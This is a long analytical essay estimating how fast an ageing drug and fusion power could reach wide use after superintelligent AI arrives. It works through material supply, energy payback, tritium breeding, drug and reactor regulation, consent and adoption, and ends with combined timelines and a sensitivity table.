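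### What the copper forecasts say

Forecasters expect a copper shortage even without an industrial explosion. S&P Global's *'Substantial Shortfall' in Copper Supply Widens as the Race for AI* (2026) projects that demand will grow by half, to 42 million tonnes in 2040, leaving supply 10 million tonnes short even with much more recycling. The IEA expects copper mines to produce about 25% less than the world needs in 2035.

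These gaps compare future demand with the output of existing and planned mines. Higher prices would narrow them by leading people to use less copper and open more mines. The IEA's estimate of the gap shrank from 30% to 25% in a single year as projects advanced, mainly in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Zambia. Large mining companies, which benefit when governments worry about supply, also supported the S&P Global study. But the forecasts show how little extra copper is on the way. In Binder's summary case, electricity output would grow by half in under three years, about the same growth that S&P Global expects in copper demand over fifteen years.

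Robots themselves would add fairly little to copper demand. S&P Global estimates that operating a billion humanoid robots by 2040 would take about 1.6 million tonnes of copper a year, or 6% of present demand. The power supply and factories supporting them would need far more.

### By-products and export controls

Some important materials are produced almost entirely as by-products of other metals. Gallium comes mostly from refining aluminium ore, germanium and indium largely from zinc, and cobalt mostly from copper and nickel. A higher gallium price encourages refiners to recover more of it from their existing ore, but hardly anyone would produce more aluminium just for the gallium. By-product supply would keep up if production of every metal grew at the same pace, but shortages arise when demand for a by-product grows faster than demand for the main metal.

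They can also arise when output of the main product falls. Over 15% of new copper comes from a process that uses sulphuric acid, and most of the sulphur for the acid comes from cleaning oil and gas. In 2026 the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off about half of the world's seaborne sulphur trade, and some copper producers had only 30 to 60 days' supply left. An economy that gave up oil and gas would have to mine sulphur or recover more of it from metal ores.

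Rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, raise a similar problem because they occur together. Dysprosium helps the magnets in motors withstand heat, but refiners have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of material for each tonne of it. An economy that needed dysprosium quickly could stockpile the rest. Motors can work without rare earths, but the usual alternative magnets store only about a tenth as much energy, so the motors would be larger or weaker.

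Refining is concentrated in very few countries. The IEA found that the largest refining country's share averaged 72% in 2025 across the key minerals other than rare earths. That April, China restricted exports of seven heavy rare earths, including dysprosium, and some carmakers outside China had to cut production or stop temporarily. China announced wider controls in October, then suspended them until November 2026.

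Money alone wouldn't have solved the rare earth supply problem quickly. Tripling the price of rare earths would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car, and the IEA thinks about $60 billion over ten years could diversify the supply of magnet materials. But the factories must exist before a shortage begins, and few companies outside China make the specialized equipment, with only one making it for an important step in magnet production. A country without its own refineries could therefore fall years behind in a robot boom even if the world had enough ore.

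### Energy payback and the limit it sets

A power source can't supply energy for growth until it has produced as much as went into building it. The time this takes is its energy payback time. If a solar farm has a payback time of one year and all its output goes into building more solar farms, the total can grow by at most its own size each year. In general:

maximum growth rate = 1 ÷ energy payback time

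A one-year payback allows a continuous growth rate of 1 a year, or a doubling about every eight months. The economy would grow more slowly because it also needs energy for other things.

In the fourth part of his series, Binder uses his input-output tables to apply the same idea to whole industries. He compares today's energy supply with an economy that runs entirely on solar electricity.

| | Present energy supply | All solar electricity |
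|---|---|---|
| Payback time of the power industry | 1 month | 19 months |
| Growth limit from power alone | 12.3 a year | 0.64 a year |
| Maximum growth of the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |
| Doubling time of the whole economy | 7 months | 17 months |

The fuel-burning industry needs less equipment because its fuel already contains the energy, so its payback time is short. These figures seem to leave out construction delays, so the comparison between the two growth rates matters more than either rate alone. Building batteries for the night would slow the solar economy's growth further.

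Growth could start with fossil fuels, but oil would run short first. The world has used about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that building today's stock of capital took about 500 billion barrels. Building three more stocks of that size would use up all the remaining oil, so present methods could support an economy at most four times today's size. Counting the oil that vehicles and factories would burn in the meantime lowers the limit to about three times. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal would last longer still, though burning that much coal would be disastrous for the climate. Industry can make liquid fuel from coal and gas, so the oil limit would force a change of methods but wouldn't necessarily stop growth.

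Binder also asks how fast a solar economy could grow with better technology. He designs, with help from an AI model, a system of very thin panels and light equipment that only has to last a year, since durability matters little when growth is fast. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the payback time is 10.4 days. Including the energy used to build the factories gives this equation:

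g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

Here g is the growth rate per day. The 154g term reflects that when growth is faster, factories have less time to make up for the energy used to build them. The solution is about 0.054 per day, or a doubling every 13 days. Including delays lengthens Binder's doubling time to 16 days.

Nobody has built such a system, and its perovskite solar cells are not yet in large-scale production. Scaling the design to about 100 terawatts, over five times the world's present energy use, would also require more caesium and iodine than today's reserves contain. The calculation gives good reason to think that energy doesn't have to limit growth to one doubling a year forever. But it is little help in estimating growth in the first few years, when the economy would have to expand with the panels and power stations we already know how to make.

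### How fast electricity is growing now

World electricity generation grew by about 4% in 2024, or roughly 1,200 terawatt-hours, a rate that would double it in about 18 years. Binder's four-year doubling would require about six times as much new output each year. China grew nearly that fast when it doubled its generation between 2002 and 2007, mostly with coal. World solar generation doubled in the three years to 2024 but still supplied only about 7% of electricity.

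Data centres account for a small part of this growth, though their added demand can overwhelm a local grid. The IEA estimated in 2025 that they used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and would use about 945 by 2030, an average increase of nearly 90 terawatt-hours a year.

S&P Global expects total electricity demand to rise by almost 50% by 2040. Annual demand would grow by about 1,000 terawatt-hours each year, which about 130 new one-gigawatt reactors could supply if they ran 90% of the time. S&P Global exaggerates the task by comparing it with adding more than 650 such reactors a year. That much new capacity would be needed only if it came from sources that run part of the time, such as solar panels.

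### Tritium for a thousandfold expansion of fusion

Most fusion designs need tritium, which hardly exists in nature and decays with a half-life of 12.3 years. The civilian supply is about 25 kilograms, mostly a by-product of Canadian fission reactors. A one-gigawatt fusion plant would burn roughly 110 kilograms a year, so it would have to make its own by surrounding the hot gas with lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it.

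The breeding ratio is the amount of tritium a plant makes for each unit it burns, after losses. A plant with a ratio above one has some left over to start other plants:

growth rate of the stock = (breeding ratio − 1) × yearly burn ÷ starting stock per plant − 0.056

The 0.056 is the fraction that decays each year. Nobody has tested a full breeding system, so the breeding ratio and the starting stock are uncertain.

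| Breeding ratio | Tritium needed to start a plant | Doubling time | Time from 25 kg to enough for 800 plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 2 kg | 6–7 weeks | 9 months |
| 1.05 | 5 kg | 8 months | 5 years |
| 1.02 | 10 kg | 4 years | 35 years |

The last column assumes that builders have a new plant ready as soon as there is tritium to start it. The earlier best case had 800 plants running five years after the first, including a three-year trial of a few plants. In the middle row, five plants would save enough tritium during the trial to start only about 14 more, so reaching 800 would take six to seven years in all.

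Fission reactors could supply some of the missing tritium. The United States makes tritium for its nuclear weapons by putting lithium rods into power reactors, and plans to get about a kilogram a year from each of two reactors. If 100 reactors did this during the three-year trial, they would produce enough to start about 50 more fusion plants and bring the total time back to a little over five years. Fusion plants might also start on deuterium alone and slowly build up their own tritium, but their output would be low for months or years.

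Lithium itself would not be scarce. Eight hundred plants would use up about 3,000 tonnes a year, roughly 1% of what mines produce. But many designs need lithium enriched in its lighter isotope, and few facilities can enrich it. Some designs also need hundreds of tonnes of beryllium per plant, about as much as the world mines in a year. Designers who expect to build hundreds of plants would do better to use lead.

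## Regulation, adoption and consent

Builders with enough tritium, steel and robots for hundreds of fusion plants would still need licences, sites and customers. Regulators may take time to permit a technology, buyers may take years to want it, and governments or companies may decide to hold it back. These delays come from people, not physical limits, so anyone making an estimate has to ask whether people could skip them and what they would lose by doing so.

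For each decision, an estimator can record who makes it, how long it takes now, and how much of that time is spent on reading, queueing, legal notice periods and waiting for evidence. AI could do most of the reading and shorten the queue, and legislators can change the notice periods. Waiting for evidence is already part of the time for the trial or test, so counting it here would count it twice.

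Whatever time is left delays a project only if it falls on the critical path. An 18-month licence review adds nothing if it runs alongside three years of construction, but it adds at least six months if AI cuts construction to one year.

### Permission to sell a drug

Ordinary FDA reviews take six to ten months, according to PBS's *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*. For a new drug, the review period starts 60 days after the company applies, so the full wait is eight to twelve months. The European Medicines Agency has 210 days to assess a drug, but it stops the clock while the company answers questions, and the whole process usually takes more than a year.

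In June 2025 the FDA announced faster review of drugs that serve national priorities. Its *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* sets a review target of one to two months and keeps the usual standards for safety and effectiveness. Companies submit much of their material about two months early, and senior staff discuss the application together instead of passing it between offices.

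BioSpace's *Boehringer Wins Speedy Lung Cancer Approval Under Commissioner’s Priority Program* (2026) reports that the FDA approved a lung cancer drug in six weeks. This was a favourable case because the FDA had approved the drug for other patients six months earlier. Another company with a voucher from the same program waited four months and was rejected. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor, told PBS that such short reviews have no scientific precedent and that the FDA lacks the resources to do them thoroughly.

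The FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers for faster review by November 2026, when Reuters reported that it had quietly shelved the programme. BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* adds that the commissioner who started it had left in May, and that the FDA says the work is continuing. The nine products still waiting may go back to reviews of 10 to 12 months, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*. Officials can cut review times within months, but their successors can bring back the longer times just as quickly, so it would be unwise to base a long-range estimate on the best time achieved so far.

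An AI could probably check an application in hours. An independent check would still be worth having, since the company profits from approval. If the company and the regulator used copies of the same model, they might miss the same mistake. But an independent review doesn't have to take ten months, and even an instant one would take less than a year off the 6 to 18 years estimated for the ageing drug.

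Countries could also save time before trials begin. Teslo explains that in Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the regulator has been notified. American companies usually need clearance from the FDA as well as an ethics board. Industry leaders told her informally that Australian sites start giving people the drug about twice as fast as American ones. Teslo would reserve FDA intervention for riskier products, such as new gene therapies. She also cites an estimate that getting a treatment to market a year sooner raises research investment by 7% to 23%, so faster permission to start trials could also lead to more drug candidates.

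### Permission to build a reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved three notable reactor projects in 2026.

| Project | Formal review began | Construction permit | Months | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraPower, Wyoming | May 2024 | March 2026 | 22 | Application filed two months before |
| Tennessee Valley Authority | July 2025 | September 2026 | 14 | Early site permit in 2019 |
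| X-energy and Dow, Texas | May 2025 | November 2026 | 18 | Talks with the NRC since 2018 |

The details come from Power Magazine's *A Historic First*, Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026) and Port Lavaca Wave's *NRC approves construction permit for X-energy and Dow project*. These reviews were much quicker than the 47 months for Vogtle 3, but Vogtle's licence covered operation as well as construction. The three new projects each need a separate operating licence, but the companies can apply for it during construction, so it may not delay the projects.

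Much of the pressure for speed comes from a May 2025 executive order. It gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) 18 months to rewrite its rules and told it to set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). In March 2026, the NRC said it was on target to finish the rules by 23 November (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). But a September timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) put the final environmental and radiation rules in February 2027, nearly three months late.

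Some of the new rules let applicants reuse earlier work. The NRC has settled 100 of 119 environmental issues in advance for reactors and sites that meet standard assumptions, according to National Law Review's *NRC’s Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026). Companies can also reuse test data from government demonstration reactors. Nuclear Engineering International reports that NRC officials expect another new licensing framework to cut reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of applying.

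Another rule saves time by letting contested hearings, where opponents of a licence argue their case, overlap with the NRC's technical review. These hearings used to wait for the review and often took years. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports that hearings will now begin soon after the NRC accepts an objection, with limits of 18, 12 or 6 months. The NRC's general counsel says hearings will never be on the critical path. The 12-month limit generally covers further copies of a reactor already built and operated, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The rule applies only to hearings announced on or after 3 December 2026, so there are no results yet.

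Regulators can overlap steps and reuse sound data without lowering the safety standard. Losing experienced reviewers is more worrying. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports an unusually high number of departures from the NRC and a White House proposal to cut nearly 200 more jobs. AI could help the remaining staff, but they would have to know when to distrust it.

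Fusion should be easier to license than fission, because it has no chain reaction that could run out of control. In 2023 the NRC chose to regulate fusion machines under rules like those for particle accelerators, and Congress put this approach into law the next year. Regulators still have to consider the tritium and the radioactive walls, and they have little experience with commercial fusion plants.

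Power stations and data centres also need sites and grid connections. American environmental impact statements took 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, and a 2023 law limited them to two years. Grid operators must check that a new plant or large user won't overload the lines, and repeat the check when other projects drop out. AI could do these calculations quickly, but operators can still refuse or postpone a connection. Texas, for example, paused grid approvals in August 2026.

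### Consent and challenge trials

A drug trial needs the participants' permission as well as the regulator's. Researchers must explain the risks, and volunteers can leave at any time. The judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg made voluntary consent the first principle of their 1947 code. The United States tightened its rules after the public learned in 1972 that government doctors had for decades withheld treatment from about 400 Black men with syphilis to study the disease.

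One person can consent to a trial within days, but a trial may need tens of thousands of people. AI could speed up recruitment by finding suitable volunteers and explaining the trial clearly. A very persuasive AI could also get people to agree to risks they didn't understand, which would defeat the purpose of consent.

Many ethicists think doctors should give patients a placebo only while experts are unsure which treatment is better. If an AI could predict with near certainty that a drug worked, giving a placebo to people with a deadly disease would be hard to justify. Regulators would then have to accept other evidence, or compare people who started the drug at different times.

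In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch a disease. The FDA approved a cholera vaccine in 2016 largely because it protected volunteers who drank the bacteria after being vaccinated. In 2020 Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed challenge trials for Covid-19 vaccines, and tens of thousands of people offered to take part. British researchers didn't infect their first volunteers until March 2021, when several vaccines were already in use. None of the volunteers, all young adults, became seriously ill.

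Supporters of Covid-19 challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, argued that informed adults may take risks to help others, as kidney donors do, and that an earlier vaccine would have saved many lives. Opponents replied that volunteers in 2020 couldn't know what they were agreeing to, because doctors had no reliable cure and nobody knew the long-term effects. They added that results from healthy young people might not apply to the old. The case for the trials was probably strong once it was clear how rarely young adults died of the disease, but the risk of lasting harm was still uncertain.

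Challenge trials can't help test ageing drugs, because researchers can't make someone age thirty years in a month. Looser rules could still let people take these drugs early. A 2025 Montana law, for example, allows licensed clinics to offer drugs that have passed only Phase I trials. People might then take an ageing drug for years before anyone knew whether it worked, and without a comparison group, their experience would do little to show whether it did.

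### How long adoption takes

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated in 2010 how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries. On average, a country started using a technology 45 years after it was invented. This lag was about four years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. It covers only the time until a country first used the technology, so wide use came later. But the average includes many poor countries, so it overstates the lag for a rich one.

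The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as a power source in the US economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. Electric light took 30 years to reach half of households, and personal computers later took just as long.

The historian Paul David explained much of why factories took forty years to get the full benefit of electricity. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that drove their machines. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. This often required a new building, so owners whose old factories were still sound had good reason to wait.

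AI could have worked out the better layout immediately, but someone would still have had to pay for the buildings. This cost matters less in a fast-growing economy. After three doublings, at least seven-eighths of all factories would be new, and their builders could design them for the latest technology.

The best regular figures on AI adoption come from the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses. The share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from under 4% in late 2023 to about 9% in mid-2025. The bureau then asked about use in any business function, and that share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If adoption followed an S-shaped curve at that pace, it would reach half of firms after another three and a half years and 90% after about nine. Two data points are a weak basis for a curve, and the survey counts a firm that occasionally uses a chatbot the same as one that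 has automated its accounts.

### Can AI do the work of adopting AI?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption will be slow, partly for safety reasons. Where mistakes are dangerous, organizations extend the use of AI in small steps, because they learn how reliable it is only by using it. One widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that counts of users can be misleading, since about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expect companies and regulators to insist on human control, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

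The main reply is that sufficiently capable AI could do most of the work of adoption itself. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines a "drop-in remote worker" that joins a company like a new employee. It could learn the company's old software, rewrite it and train the staff. New firms run largely by AI could also take customers from firms that were slow to change.

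This is a good answer to delays that come from learning and reorganizing, which made up much of electricity's forty years. It is a weaker answer where people want a record of safe use, because a hospital that asks for a year of results must wait a year. Inference Magazine also expects people to remain legally liable for AI systems. If a manager must approve each important decision, the manager's attention limits how fast work can proceed. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how soon organizations let AI act without a person's approval, which researchers could measure directly.

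### Choosing to go slower

Some people want to slow AI development itself. In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever other companies did. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit them too.

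President Trump took the opposite position, saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong, smart president and vowing never to "stifle" the technology. His administration's 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, presents American leadership as a matter of prosperity and national security. But at the end of September he signed a voluntary accord with six companies on internal controls and outside auditors, so the two sides seem to disagree more about speed than about checks.

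A pause before superintelligent research begins only delays the start of the period being estimated. It might even shorten the time from that start to maturity, since laboratories, mines and robot factories could keep growing during the pause. Limits on what superintelligent AI may study, build or sell would lengthen that time.

A common objection is that rivals would make any such restraint collapse. In an interview for Forethought, Binder discusses why competition makes low growth an unstable choice for a country. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one grows 3% a year while the other doubles every year. After five years the second economy is about 28 times larger, and that country could overwhelm the first militarily. The cautious country would have to speed up or trust its rival. But Binder expects the economy to double roughly every year even under heavy regulation,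 so his argument is much stronger against near-stagnation than against ordinary safety rules.

The hydrogen bomb fits the argument well. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised the United States against a crash programme to build one. Three months later, President Truman decided to go ahead. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955. Soviet physicists had begun work before the committee met, so American restraint alone would probably not have stopped them.

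Europe has held back genetically modified crops for much longer. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996 and now use them for more than 90% of their maize and soya. The European Union approved one type of modified maize for planting in 1998 and has approved almost no other modified crops for planting since, although it imports modified soya for animal feed. Trade competition didn't end this policy, probably because its cost was modest and it didn't threaten Europe's security. The policy didn't stop the technology from developing elsewhere.

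Competition between firms can end restraint quickly. Google had a capable chatbot in 2021 but was reluctant to release it, partly because it feared embarrassing mistakes. It announced a public version about ten weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

The competition argument is therefore strongest when a rival's success would be dangerous and nobody can verify that others are keeping to a joint limit. Superintelligent research as a whole may well meet both conditions. An ageing drug probably doesn't, so some countries could refuse it for decades while others approved it. One willing country is enough to produce the first working example of a technology, but worldwide use depends on many governments and buyers.

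### Ranges for the ageing drug and fusion power

The earlier totals for the ageing drug already include its approval. Uptake comes afterwards, and its speed has varied widely among past medicines. More than 80% of Americans over 65 had a first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine within six months of its authorisation. Statins, which lower cholesterol, first went on sale in 1987, but 25 years later only about a quarter of Americans over 40 took them. Statins aren't meant for everyone, but their slow uptake suggests that other medicines that prevent future illness could also spread slowly.

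Fusion depends more on governments and large buyers. France decided in 1974 to build fission reactors quickly, and nuclear power's share of its electricity rose from about 8% to about 65% by 1985. Germany closed its last working reactors in 2023. Even a permit doesn't guarantee an order. In 2027, Dow will consider only a preliminary investment decision on its Texas reactors.

The ranges below are judgements based on these cases.

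| Step | Short case (years) | Long case (years) | What would make it short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's review of the ageing drug | 0.1 | 1 | Early submission and more reviewers |
| From approval to use by half of older people in that country | 1 | 20 | A cheap pill, public funding and a clear benefit |
| Licence and site for the first fusion plant | 0.5 | 4 | Simple fusion rules and an existing power station site |
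| Buyers' wait before ordering many fusion plants | 0 | 10 | A government that commits itself in advance |

If regulators approve the ageing drug on a surrogate endpoint, many doctors may wait several more years for evidence that it extends life before prescribing it. That wait would be reasonable for healthy people who expect to take the drug for decades, but it would harm people who are already old.

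The fusion licence may not delay the first plant if regulators review the design while engineers test the materials. The ten years in the last row allow for buyers who want to see several plants run reliably, and for disputes over where to put the rest. They are added to the 5 to 27 years that builders would need to reach wide use.

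## Putting the limits together into an estimate

We now have ranges for adoption as well as for trials, tests and construction, so we can estimate both examples from start to finish. Each total is the time from the arrival of superintelligent research to the end of the longest chain of dependent steps. The fast and slow columns use the two ends of the earlier ranges, and the middle column is a judgement between them.

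### The ageing drug

| Step | Fast (years) | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find candidates and test them in animals | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| First human trials, while recruiting for the main trial | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Follow participants | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Analyse and approve | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| **Approved drug shown to slow ageing** | **5** | **about 9** | **16** |
| Spread to half of older people in that country | 1 | 5 | 20 |
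| **Wide use** | **6** | **about 14** | **36** |

Waiting for participants to age takes up more than half the time to approval in every column. The fast case needs about 80,000 volunteers and a drug that roughly halves the rate of ageing. In the slow case, persuading people to take the drug takes up most of the time to wide use.

The table leaves out approval on a surrogate endpoint, because that wouldn't show whether the drug slows ageing.

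If the first drug failed, researchers in the middle case would find out after about eight years. If they already had a second drug and volunteers to test it, another five-year trial would lead to approval in about year 14.

### Fusion power

| Step | Fast (years) | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence and site for the first machine | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Build the machines, one after another | 3 (one machine) | 10 (two) | 30 (three) |
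| Learn from each experimental machine | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| **First plant supplying a grid** | **3.5** | **12.5** | **38** |
| Trial of the first plants and buyers' wait | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Build 800 plants | 2 | 8 | 27 |
| **Wide use** | **8.5** | **25.5** | **75** |

Construction determines the date of the first plant in all three columns. Materials testing takes 2, 10 or 18 years, but it happens during construction, so it adds nothing to the totals. The totals include almost no time for the initial design.

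The fast case requires a neutron source that is already running. Otherwise the first plant would need walls that operators could replace often.

Wide use in the fast case requires about 1.6 million construction robots and plenty of tritium by year seven. The middle case requires connecting 100 gigawatts a year, about three times the record for fission reactors. The slow case is probably too pessimistic, because builders could overlap work on successive machines.

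### Which inputs matter most

With every input at its middle value, the first working example takes about 9 years for the drug and 12.5 for fusion. The next table shows how these times change when one input varies and the others stay fixed.

| Input | Low and high values | Result with the low value | Result with the high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug: following participants | 3 or 10 years | 7 | 14 |
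| Drug: candidates and animal tests | 1 or 3 years | 8 | 10 |
| Fusion: construction time per machine | 3 or 10 years | 10 | 22.5 |
| Fusion: machines in sequence | 1 or 3 | 10 | 18.5 |
| Fusion: materials tests | 2 or 18 years | 12.5 | 18 |
| Fusion: licence and site | 0.5 or 4 years | 11.5 | 15 |

If the fusion builders needed only one machine, they could finish construction in 6.5 years, but the table gives 10 years because the materials tests would then take longer than construction. Anyone who shortens one step should therefore recalculate the longest chain.

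Faster thinking would hardly change any of these totals directly. It would help much more if it led to a stronger drug, or to a fusion design good enough to make the experimental machines unnecessary.

### Average progress and the slowest fields

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that overall progress is an average, so slow fields like medicine needn't prevent a century of progress in a decade. That reasoning doesn't apply to technological maturity, which requires nearly all fields to finish.

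The two claims depend on different calculations:

average speed = sum of (each field's weight × its speed)

time to maturity = the longest (distance left ÷ speed) among the fields that matter

Suppose every field has 200 years of progress left at the old pace. Half the fields speed up 19-fold and the rest don't speed up. The average speed is ten times the old one, so the first decade brings an average of a century of progress. The fast fields are then 95% finished and the slow ones 5%. The slow fields would need 200 years to reach maturity, but extrapolating the average would put it at year 20.

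Maturity allows for a few missing capabilities, so one obscure laggard wouldn't matter. But it could hardly leave out medicine or energy.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) considers a similar problem within AI development. Training a new model takes about three months, fitting new technology into chip factories takes many months, and building factories takes years. The paper gives two reasons why the slowest parts needn't determine the overall pace. The fast parts will produce better AI, which can shorten the slow parts, and some slow parts, such as basic materials science, contribute little to AI progress.

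Only the first reason could bring maturity sooner, because basic materials science would have to be nearly finished too. It could save a lot of time. If the fast fields' discoveries made the slow ones ten times faster after the first decade, the remaining 190 years of work would take 19, and maturity would come in year 29. Some fields might have to wait for that help, since Forethought expects certain kinds of research to speed up only once robots have built more infrastructure for experiments.

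### Cycles that get shorter

Better tools could also make each generation of a technology quicker to develop than the last. If twenty generations must be developed one after another and each takes four years, the total is 80 years. If each instead takes 30% less time than the one before, the first takes 4 years, the second 2.8, the third about 2, and so on. With a minimum of six months per generation, all twenty take about 19 years.

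The minimum matters more as the number of generations grows:

| Shortest possible generation | 10 generations (years) | 20 generations | 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 1 month | 13 | 14 | 20 |
| 6 months | 14 | 19 | 59 |
| 1 year | 16 | 26 | 106 |
| 2 years | 23 | 43 | 203 |

If generations have no minimum length, the total can never exceed 4 ÷ 0.3, or about 13.3 years, however many generations remain. The first three take nearly nine of those years, so a speed-up saves the most time if it comes early. Once generations reach a minimum length, each further one adds that length to the total.

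The total also depends on how quickly the generations get shorter. If each is only 10% shorter than the last, twenty generations take 35 years. If each is 50% shorter, with the six-month minimum, they take 15.5 years, only about three years less than at 30%.

Nobody has measured this rate for superintelligent research. Chipmaking is a discouraging precedent, because new generations arrived about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s and about every two years recently. Each generation was therefore roughly 2% shorter than the last. At that rate, twenty generations would take 66 years if the first took four. But humans did that work, and each generation was harder than the last. AI that improved its own tools could shorten the generations much faster.

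The minimum time per generation will differ between fields. Suppose each new ageing drug depends on what researchers learned from the previous drug's main trial. The first drug takes nine years, each later one takes 30% less time than the one before, and none can take less than four years. Five generations would then take about 28 years. A field that works entirely on computers might get through hundreds of generations in that time.

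### What people have said about the time to maturity

Bostrom expects maturity soon after superintelligence but doesn't say how many years it would take. In a quotation published by the interviewer Vikas Shah, he says that all physically possible technologies "could be realized in short order", including some that once seemed millennia away. He reasons that invention would happen much faster, but he doesn't estimate how long construction or testing would take.

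In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calls medicine that restores youth "realistic and imminent" once superintelligence guides science. He asks how much risk of AI killing everyone is worth accepting for much longer lives. In his simplest model, a successful launch immediately lowers everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old.

A nine-year wait for the medicine would lower the model's acceptable risk only slightly, from about 97% to 96%. Including a delay was therefore largely unnecessary, so its absence from the model isn't evidence that the delay would be short. The wait would still matter a great deal to people, since about 560 million would die during it at the paper's figure of 170,000 deaths a day.

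Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes a more specific prediction from Ajeya Cotra, who has long studied AI forecasting. She thinks superhuman AIs would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology "a year or two into this process". She also told 80,000 Hours that there is a "pretty good chance" of something like 10,000 years of progress by 2050. She expects AI to surpass the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s, which would leave nearly two decades for that progress. The one-to-two-year prediction is about developing particular technologies, while the 2050 prediction is about changing the whole world, so they don't necessarily conflict. But a year or two is shorter than even the fast case for a single fusion plant.

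Davidson and Hadshar's estimates of how fast robots could multiply don't give a date for technological maturity. Neither do the objections about doubling times that Carl Shulman, who researches advanced AI, discusses in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*.

Cotra says that people in the slower camp expect it to take 50 or 100 years to spread AI and get its benefits, and hope that less red tape could cut this to 35. They mostly have in mind AI less powerful than superintelligence, so they start counting earlier. In her account, the slower camp thinks that any story of rapid change leaves out obstacles nobody has thought of, while the faster camp finds that each obstacle, when examined, might prevent growth of 1,000% a year but gives no reason for growth to stay at 2%, or even 10%.

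The two estimates above could be wrong in either direction. A list of steps can easily omit one, which makes its total too low, or miss a shortcut that a superintelligence would find, which makes it too high. One way to check for bias would be to estimate how long past projects would take, using only what their planners knew at the start, then compare the results with how long they actually took.

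The forum post *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* describes a slower route to superintelligence itself. The author expects AI to automate the development of better AI (recursive self-improvement, or RSI) between 2028 and 2032 but to keep learning new skills slowly. Robots become widely useful two or three years later, and industry takes another three to five years to convert to making them. The robot industry then doubles every year for a decade, growing about a thousandfold by 2044–2050 and supplying enough computing power to reach superintelligence. The author presents this as an upper limit and gives a 50% chance of a much faster route by 2032.

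If events followed the slow route, the time from superintelligence to maturity could be unusually short, because the robots, mines and power stations would already exist.

### Why the number of generations is unknown

Epoch AI argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but much less about how difficult particular technologies are. It proposes choosing one technology, stating exactly what the AI can do, and estimating the time or resources needed. The only public example it can think of is Binder's solar power design.

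Epoch AI argues that even if nobody can predict a superintelligence, an estimate for expert-level AI would give a likely upper limit on how long a superintelligence would take. If a billion AIs, each as good as a top human expert, could build something in five years, a billion smarter ones could presumably do it at least as fast.

Engineers have sometimes foreseen technologies decades before anyone built them. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Epoch AI cites this example, but acknowledges that it chose its examples because they succeeded. It also cites Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who worked out how humanity could, within decades, launch probes to the whole reachable universe. Such studies can show that a technology is possible, but not how many prototypes will fail before one works.

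For a few quantities, physics can help estimate how much improvement is left. Davidson and colleagues estimate the room for growth in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Software might contribute 12 more tenfold improvements, chip technology 6, and chip production 5 if it uses only energy captured on Earth. At the recent pace of about one tenfold improvement a year, all 23 would take 23 years. At the theoretical maximum Davidson and colleagues give, one doubling a day, they would take about 11 weeks. Even if the total of 23 is right, the time could be almost anything between these figures.

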